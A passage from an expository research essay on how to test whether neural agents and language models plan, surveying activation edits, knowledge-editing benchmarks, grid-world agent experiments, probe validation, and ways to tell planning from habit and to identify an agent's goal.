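1. They ran the Dallas prompt and found the features that stand for Texas.
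2. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that stand for California.
3. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones.

The model then answered "Sacramento". Other swaps worked too, although some needed a stronger edit when the new place wasn't a US state. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

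The swap is a world-state edit because it changes a fact about where Dallas is. It is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate conclusion, but the experimenters supplied California, so the model only had to get from the state to its capital. Changing the city from Dallas to Oakland would leave two steps. But the graph also showed a shortcut that bypasses the state, so a model that had memorised a link from Oakland to Sacramento could pass that test without using either step.

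Lindsey and colleagues also edited a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small". They separately changed the operation from opposite to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", and the language of the answer, and the model responded correctly to each change. An edit that changed both the operation and the word, making the correct answer a synonym of "hot", would be harder to pass with a memorised response.

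### Changing the word a line is heading for

In another experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" instead and also changed words earlier in the line.

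The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They tried a similar edit at different positions in one poem, and it worked only at the line break.

This is a plan edit, because the features represent a word the model is going to write. As in the Sokoban plan edits, the experimenters chose the destination, but here the model had to find most of the words leading to it. The 70% figure doesn't measure how well it found them. One of the successful lines describes a bot that tried to be "helpful and green", where "green" looks more like an addition at the end than a word the line was built around. Another ends in "hare", so the researchers seem to have counted some near misses.

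Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

### Editing a fact and asking what follows

A larger body of research edits facts in a model's weights, so that the change persists from one prompt to the next, and then asks questions whose answers depend on the change. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built an early benchmark from chains of two to four facts. In one example, the question asks for the headquarters of the company that employed the creator of the film character WALL-E. The benchmark makes two edits at once, but it helps to see what each would do alone:

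| Edit | WALL-E's creator | Creator's employer | Employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Andrew Stanton | Pixar | Emeryville |
| The creator becomes James Watt | James Watt | University of Glasgow | Glasgow |
| The University of Glasgow moves to Beijing | Andrew Stanton | Pixar | Emeryville |
| Both | James Watt | University of Glasgow | Beijing |

The correct answer to the double edit, "Beijing", depends on both changes, but a model that simply repeats what it has just learned would also give it. The first edit alone would test inference better, because its answer, Glasgow, appears nowhere in the edit.

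Zhong and colleagues mainly tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and kept only chains whose original facts the model could recall one at a time. Before any edit, it correctly answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions. They then edited it with ROME, a method that writes a new fact into one layer's weights. The edited model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions. Prompting it to write out its intermediate steps raised the multi-step score to 19.9%.

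Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used six kinds of test, two of which require a two-step inference. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, one test requires the model to give the profession of Prince's sibling, which the edit doesn't state. The other requires it to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The edit contains that answer, but the model has to work out that the founder is Prince.

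The researchers counted only edits that the model could recall and questions it had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the methods that edit weights averaged between 38% and 66% across the six tests. Input edits, which put the new fact in the prompt, gave the best results overall. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they beat ROME by 29 points on average. However, on one set of questions like the one about the sibling's profession, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0% with the fact in the prompt and 54.3% with ROME.

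These benchmarks test inference from an edited fact, not pursuit of a goal. The model only answers a question, so it never has to choose between actions by comparing their outcomes. Combining facts as these benchmarks require is necessary for planning but not sufficient.

### Why a new fact often goes no further

Recent studies still find a gap between recalling a new fact and using it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, recalled 61.5% of the edited facts after being edited with ROME but answered only 12.5% of multi-step questions correctly. A method that edits the pathways between facts narrowed the gap from 49 percentage points to about 25. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found a gap both for edits in the prompt and for edits in the weights, and the gap was larger in smaller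 models.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, shows that an average score can hide much of the problem. Of 300 two-step test cases from MQuAKE, 241 had the newly written fact as their last step, so the answer was the very word the model had just learned. Plain fine-tuning, which trains the model on sentences stating the new fact, got 81% to 89% of such questions right. Shi therefore scored the other kind separately, using 213 questions in which the new fact comes first and the model has to supply the second:

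| Model | Before editing, with the original facts | Fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 42% | 78% |

CaKE adds practice questions that require reasoning with the new fact, but they barely helped. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, is based on a diagnosis of where the inference fails.

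Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, and is then asked for her country's head of state. The model can answer "Japan" when asked for her country, but in the middle layers, where it looks up the head of state, its activations for "her country" are no closer to Japan than before fine-tuning. Shi replaced those activations with the ones the unedited model produces when it processes the new country's name. When the questions were phrased as sentences to complete, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

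The replacement resembles the swap of Texas for California, but on a much larger set of questions. It is strong evidence that the edited models could still take the second step and that many of their failures came from a missing intermediate conclusion. LEGIBLE supplies it during training by adding a penalty

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the edited model's activations for a phrase such as "her country" and e is the original model's activations for "Japan". The accuracies in the table come from a preprint by a single author, so they need independent replication, but the improvement appeared in all four models.

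ROME has a different weakness. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used it to write facts into different layers of GPT-J and tested two-step questions:

| Layers edited | Accuracy when the first fact is edited | Accuracy when the second fact is edited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

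According to the researchers, the model computes the first step in earlier layers than the second. If the second fact is only in layer 5, the model may pass that layer before the first step has determined which fact to look up. Copying the fact into six layers raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%.

The whole gain came from questions where the second fact was edited, and their answer is the word in the edit. The copies also changed the model's answers about similar, unedited subjects. On a separate test, it kept the correct answer for these subjects 76.3% of the time after one edit, but only 17.0% after six. He and colleagues warn that ROME can make a model favour the edited answer whatever the question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating the new word, as in the Beijing example. An experimenter could check this by asking two-step questions of the same form whose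 chains don't include the edited fact.

Some failures have nothing to do with the edit. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes models that answer every single-step question correctly but fail to combine the answers, so evaluators need to compare results after an edit with those of the unedited model. Longer chains also give more chances for error. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that accuracy after an edit tends to fall as the number of steps rises, but an agent that takes each step correctly 90% of the time would complete 66% of four-step chains (0.9<sup>4</sup>), so the decline alone doesn't show a limit on how far the model can carry an edit.

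If the model writes out its steps, the experimenter can score those too. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer as correct only if all the intermediate answers are also right. But editing can disrupt the written reasoning. *CRANE* (2026), a study of reasoning models that handle images and text, found that some edits destroyed the format of the reasoning and that some models produced arguments against the new fact. In either case, a model may give the wrong final answer even though it could have drawn the right inference.

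### An agent that reads its maze as text

To study how a language model pursues a goal, researchers have to give it actions to choose from. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text, wrote brief reasoning and chose a direction.

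The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. It also fell with more walls, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. A planner that makes more mistakes on harder grids would show this pattern, but so would an agent that follows the goal-direction rule, because walls make that rule less accurate.

The researchers also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance in 300 pairs of grids. This is evidence against a strong preference for particular directions, such as always going right when in doubt. It provides little evidence about planning, because the goal-direction rule works equally well on a rotated or reflected grid.

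A test with a key and a locked door comes closer to a world-state edit. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This success is less impressive because the agent's prompt included an instruction to fetch the key first if a door was in its way. Another set of grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a long explanation of keys and doors even when there was no door.

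### Reading the agent's map and trying to change it

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The decoded positions of the agent and goal were on average less than two squares off, but the probe often missed walls.

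The researchers then asked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map:

| Wall density | Moves that are best on the real grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
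| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The goal-direction rule could also explain this result. If the decoded map leaves out a wall, heading straight for the goal looks like the best move on that map, even if the agent never used the map to work out a route.

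Decoding the agent's future moves gave limited evidence of a plan. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Longer sequences were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, but even then the decoder got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but this is a weak baseline because routes contain straight stretches, where a decoder that keeps predicting the same move will often be right.

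To check whether the agent uses its map, Arghal and colleagues also edited the model's activations. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the goal stood in different places and no move was best in both. They copied activations from one run into the other and recorded the next move. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. In 144 control cases where the best move was the same in both grids, the edit never changed the move.

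Even the successful edits show little about how the model uses its map. Copying every layer at the changed squares has almost the same effect as giving the model the other grid to read. Copying every layer just before the answer can transfer a decision the model has already made. The researchers did not use their probes to rewrite the decoded map, and they moved only the agent or the goal, never a wall. They also measured only one move, which a rule of moving toward the goal could often get right.

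A stricter experiment could start with an ordinary input edit. The experimenter would make pairs of grids that differ by one wall, several moves from the agent, that reverses the best first move, and would score that move and the ones after it. The full grid should stay visible, because hiding part of it would make it hard to tell whether a model lacks competence or lacks a goal. When Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares until the agent came near them, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

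If the agent passed, the experimenter could leave the text unchanged and copy the wall's activations in a limited range of layers before every move. The agent's moves would be better evidence than its explanation of them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its features showed that it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel.

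## How should a failure or a success be read?

An agent that misses the correct response to an edit may still plan. The edit may have changed one record of the fact and left others unchanged, or pushed the activations so far from their normal range that the network stopped working properly. The correct response may also require looking more steps ahead than the agent can search. A failure is evidence against planning only after the experimenter has ruled out these explanations.

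### Did the edit take hold?

The most direct way to check an internal edit is to read the new fact back from the network. This requires a different probe from the one that supplied the edit's direction, because the arithmetic guarantees that the original probe will output the new fact. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) train separate "validation probes" on different data and use them to give each edit two scores.

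*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed its target. For an edit that writes in a new value, it equals the probability that the validation probe gives to that value afterwards. *Selectivity* measures how well the edit left another fact alone:

s = 1 − d/m

Here d is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probe's probabilities for the other fact, and m is the largest value d could have taken.

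Suppose an experimenter edits a network to open a wall. Afterwards, one validation probe gives "open" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. But on a probe for the goal's side of the maze, the probability of "left" has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, and "right" has risen from 0.05 to 0.40. Then d = 0.35, m = 0.95 and selectivity is 0.63. The edit has opened the wall but also partly moved the goal, so an unexpected move might be a sensible response to a world the experimenter didn't intend.

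Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on BERT, an older language model, by changing whether it represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that write in a new value did better in all layers than methods that only erase the old one, so to remove a wall, an experimenter should probably write in "open" instead of erasing the record of the wall. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method with perfect completeness on two language models, one with 8 billion parameters.

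Even perfect completeness at one place in the network doesn't rule out copies of the old fact elsewhere. The Manhattan taxi network, for example, tracks its position by reading its activations at several earlier moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the record of these earlier positions, the current intersection became harder to decode. An edit made only at the latest move could therefore fade over later moves. Validation probes should also read later layers and later moves to check whether the old fact comes back.

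### Is the fault in the edit or in the agent?

A probe can read a fact that the network doesn't use, so the experimenter should also make the same change in the input. If the agent responds to a wall drawn on the board but not to one written into its activations, the internal edit is the problem. If it responds to neither, the editing method is unlikely to be the only problem.

Random edits of the same size, made at the same place and for the same number of moves, test whether a failure could be due to damage from the edit. If they disrupt the agent's moves as much as the real edit does, the failure shows little about planning.

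An edit's success can depend heavily on its method and strength. In the teleportation test, Beckmann and colleagues reached a 93.0% success rate by adding the new position and subtracting the old one, both at strength 1.5. The rate was 76.5% with both at strength 1, and 49.0% when they added at strength 1 and subtracted at strength 3. They also tried directions from linear probes instead of differences between averages, and these never succeeded in more than 59.0% of scenes. An experimenter who had tried only probe directions would have recorded many failures even though the network does use its map.

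### Did the agent run out of search?

A series of cuts from the second link to the sixth in the two-corridor layout can reveal a limit on search, because different agents would produce different patterns:

- An agent that searches four moves ahead switches for cuts up to the fourth link, then keeps to its old route for deeper cuts.
- An agent that checks the corridor link by link, with a 5% chance of losing track at each one, gets worse gradually. It responds correctly 90% of the time to a cut at the second link and 74% at the sixth.
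- An agent that follows the goal-direction rule goes the wrong way for every cut in the series.

Layouts should stay the same in everything except the depth of the edit. When Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on grid worlds, accuracy fell with grid size and wall density, even with other factors held constant. Distance to the goal mattered much only on the larger grids. If deeper edits came with larger grids, a drop in performance could come from the size alone. An agent with a recurrent network should also get extra thinking time on the edits it fails, since a few thinking steps were enough to solve longer corridors in Sokoban.

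The following table combines the controls. It assumes that the agent failed to respond correctly to an internal edit.

| Validation probe reads the new fact | Response to the same change in the input | Random edits of equal size | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, or only briefly | correct | harmless | the edit left other copies of the fact in place |
| yes | correct | disruptive | the edit damaged the network |
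| yes | correct | harmless | the network doesn't use the fact where the edit wrote it |
| yes | correct for shallow edits only | harmless | search is limited, or errors build up with each step |
| yes | wrong at every depth beyond one, and matches a simpler rule | harmless | the policy doesn't plan in these layouts |
| yes | wrong, even in layouts where a simpler rule would work | harmless | the layouts are too hard for the agent to test planning |

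These explanations are the most likely but not certain, because an incomplete edit can also be given to an agent with a short search. An agent whose moves match a simpler rule may be able to plan but doesn't because it is too confident in its old estimates.

### Can an edit produce the right move in the wrong way?

Damage can also produce the move the experimenter hoped for. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose that a network's ordinary activations are pairs of numbers that all lie within a circle of radius r, and that two of them, measured from the centre, are (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first number of the first pair into the second gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle,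 although each number is ordinary by itself.

This does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But the unusual state may activate a hidden pathway, one that ordinary inputs never use. Such a pathway could make an agent turn right at the fork even though the network never inferred that the left-hand corridor was closed.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts. Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful edits depended on the pathways by switching them off.

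On a task where the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far edited activations are from ordinary ones did worse than chance at detecting edits that worked through a planted pathway. Those edits tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than the other edits did.

A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later unit within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

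In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task did so for one type of edit, which Liu and Chen had found with an optimiser after excluding the directions that normally carry the answer. The results suggest that such success through the wrong mechanism is uncommon with ordinary edits, though the check could have missed pathways that keep every unit in range. The risk seems greater when a search selects edits for their effect on the answer. An experimenter should therefore choose the edit's direction and strength on one set of layouts, test the agent on another, and check that making the same change in the input produces the same move.

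### Habits that look like planning

Even if the edit worked as intended, a correct response may come from a habit that uses a richer description of the situation than the experimenter had in mind. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed this with simulations of the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate planning from habit.

On each trial, the subject chooses action A or B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but sometimes they lead to the opposite states. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes over time. Suppose the subject chooses A, reaches b by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A subject acting from simple habit repeats A because it was just rewarded, while a subject who plans switches to B because B leads to b more reliably.

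Akam and colleagues built an agent that makes the same switch without considering where either action leads. It learns a fixed response to each possible outcome of the previous trial:

| Previous trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| reward in a | A |
| reward in b | B |
| no reward in a | B |
| no reward in b | A |

A more sophisticated agent uses recent rewards to estimate which state is currently better and has a fixed response to each estimate. In a simplified version of the task, it earned about as much reward as a planner, and the usual analyses of the two agents' choices gave very similar results. The researchers could still distinguish them by fitting models to 100,000 simulated trials per agent, but they expected this to be harder with real subjects, who provide less data and may mix strategies.

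As a remedy, they propose reversing the links from time to time, so that A usually leads to b and B to a. After a reward in a, the correct choice is then A under one set of links and B under the other. The correct response depends on the combination of the reward's location and the current links, as it did with the goal and the crossover. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* later used a task with such reversals for this reason. The reversals make fixed responses harder to learn, but a subject with enough practice could still learn one for each combination.

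### Planning that training has already done

Akam and colleagues suggest that habits of this kind can grow out of planning. Someone who has often worked out the best route to their job may eventually choose one just by noticing whether it is rush hour. Training a network on many procedurally generated mazes could have a similar effect, because it rewards any computation that finds good moves, including one that recognises a type of layout and responds at once.

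The two-corridor layout shows how much such a mapping can get right. Each of its 13 links can be present or absent, which gives 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 layouts, and the agent can reach the goal in 191 of them. A single unit can make the best first move in all 191 by counting the six left-hand links and sending the agent left if all six are present, and right otherwise. This unit responds correctly to a cut at any depth but needs only one step of computation, so a series of deeper cuts would not reveal the lack of multi-step inference.

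One can reasonably argue that such an agent is a planner. If its mapping gives the right move in every new layout, the agent does what a planner does. It responds to distant facts, and an observer who knows the goal can predict its moves. It would seem arbitrary to deny that it plans just because it gets the answer quickly, especially as a planner's search could also run in parallel.

But the mapping works only for the family of layouts it was fitted to. If we lengthen both corridors by one room and cut the last link on the left, the unit still finds its six links and sends the agent left into a dead end. If we instead open the wall between side room D and the goal, the right-hand route becomes shorter, but the unit still sends the agent left. A planner can handle both changes with the procedure it already uses, if it can search far enough.

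Another way to distinguish a search from a mapping that finishes in one pass is to allow extra computation, since only the search can use it to go deeper. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent's internal plans emerged during training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra thinking steps. This supports the view that the agent works out at least part of its route when it acts, though a network could also use extra steps just to gather information from distant squares.

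The disagreement is partly about the word "planner". The counting unit is a borderline case, since it checks that one whole corridor is open. But the two views lead to different predictions outside the training range. An experimenter can test them by training an agent on mazes with limited edit depths, then testing it at greater depths with and without extra computation. If the agent succeeds well beyond its training depths, a stored mapping becomes a much less likely explanation.

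### What does success at long goals imply?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of multi-stage goals, its policy must contain a model of its environment. This holds however the agent was trained and whatever happens inside it.

Let P be the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The *goal depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent may have to achieve in order. (This differs from edit depth, since a single sub-goal can take many moves.) The failure rate δ sets how much worse the agent may be than an ideal one: it must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. For n greater than 1, an experimenter can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

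|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.20 at a depth of 10, 0.085 at a depth of 50 and 0.027 at a depth of 500.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Both require it to return to s and take action a repeatedly, say ten times. It achieves one goal if the action leads to s′ more than r times, and the other if it does so at most r times. A good agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. If P is 0.8, the action leads to s′ more than seven times with probability 0.68, but more than eight times with probability only 0.38. So as the experimenter raises r, an ideal agent switches goals at r = 8, which reveals that P is roughly 0.8.

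The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the transition probabilities never change, and the agent has at least two actions;
- the agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances;
- the limit on failures holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

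In most mazes a given move always has the same result, so P is 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero. It is this low because the theorem's assumptions are demanding. If a move never leads to s′, a goal that requires it to do so is impossible, and an agent that meets the limit on failures can never choose that goal over an achievable one. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the cheese-maze network, because that network doesn't accept goals of this kind, or to the taxi network, because it accepts a single destination but not a sequence of sub-goals.

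Real agents may not have to meet the conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

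Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that optimises only the next step give no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect at goals that must be achieved immediately after the first action. For such goals, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. This result agrees with the earlier conclusion that edits whose correct response is a single move provide weak evidence of planning.

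The theorem also doesn't settle the dispute about stored mappings. It shows that the policy contains the information in a model, but as Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A mapping learned in training could contain the same information if it handled enough goals.

In a footnote, Richens and colleagues warn that edit experiments can be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond consistently to edits to its world model is close to assuming that it has one. An experiment that the agent could fail doesn't depend on this assumption. But the warning applies to an experimenter who tries many edits and reports only those that produce the planner's move.

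### Planning towards which goal?

Even conclusive evidence that an agent plans would not identify its goal. Richens and colleagues describe how, under suitable assumptions, a policy, a goal or a model of the environment can be worked out from the other two. An experimenter who observes only the policy knows neither the goal nor the model.

Suppose twelve rooms form a ring, numbered like a clock face, with each room linked to its two neighbours. The agent starts in room 12 and sees the whole ring. In training, the cheese was always in room 4, so the agent may have learned either to go to the cheese or to go to room 4.

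The experimenter removes the link between rooms 3 and 4, and the agent sets off anticlockwise on an eight-move detour. This is evidence of planning, because a goal-direction rule would still send the agent clockwise. But it doesn't show which of the two goals the agent has, since both predict the same detour. Moving the cheese to room 8 and leaving the links alone would distinguish the goals, but it wouldn't test planning, because an agent that heads towards the cheese makes the same move as one that plans a route to it.

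To answer both questions, the experimenter has to combine route edits with goal edits:

| Cheese in room | Missing link | Plans a route to the cheese | Plans a route to room 4 | Heads towards the cheese | Heads towards room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| 4 | 3–4 | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| 8 | none | anticlockwise | clockwise | anticlockwise | clockwise |
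| 3 | 3–4 | clockwise | anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| 5 | 4–5 | anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| 5 | none | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |

The most useful layouts put the cheese next to room 4 and remove the link between them. Only an agent that plans a route to the cheese goes anticlockwise when the cheese is in room 5, and only an agent that plans a route to room 4 does so when the cheese is in room 3. The experimenter can use the last layout to detect an agent that has only learned to go anticlockwise whenever the cheese is in room 5. The experimenter should also remove other links, such as the one between rooms 1 and 2, to detect an agent that responds only to particular gaps.

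An agent may also have both goals and plan a route to the cheese or room 4, whichever is nearer. With the cheese in room 3 and link 3–4 missing, it goes clockwise to the cheese, three moves away. With the cheese in room 5 and link 4–5 missing, it goes clockwise to room 4, four moves away. In both layouts it behaves exactly as an agent following the goal-direction rule would. A layout with the cheese in room 4 and link 3–4 missing distinguishes them, because the agent with both goals then takes the detour.

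Arghal and colleagues tested for a second goal in a similar way. They gave their language model grids with two equally short routes to the goal in its instructions, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference between the routes would have done so in about half of them, so the key seems to have attracted it, unless it had another reason to prefer that route. A test that scored only whether the agent took a shortest route would have missed this, because both routes would have passed.

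Identifying a goal from behaviour alone requires strong assumptions about how well the agent acts, and Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet them. For a real agent, crossing route edits with goal edits can show which of the listed combinations of goal and mechanism best fits its behaviour, but the true combination may not be on the list.
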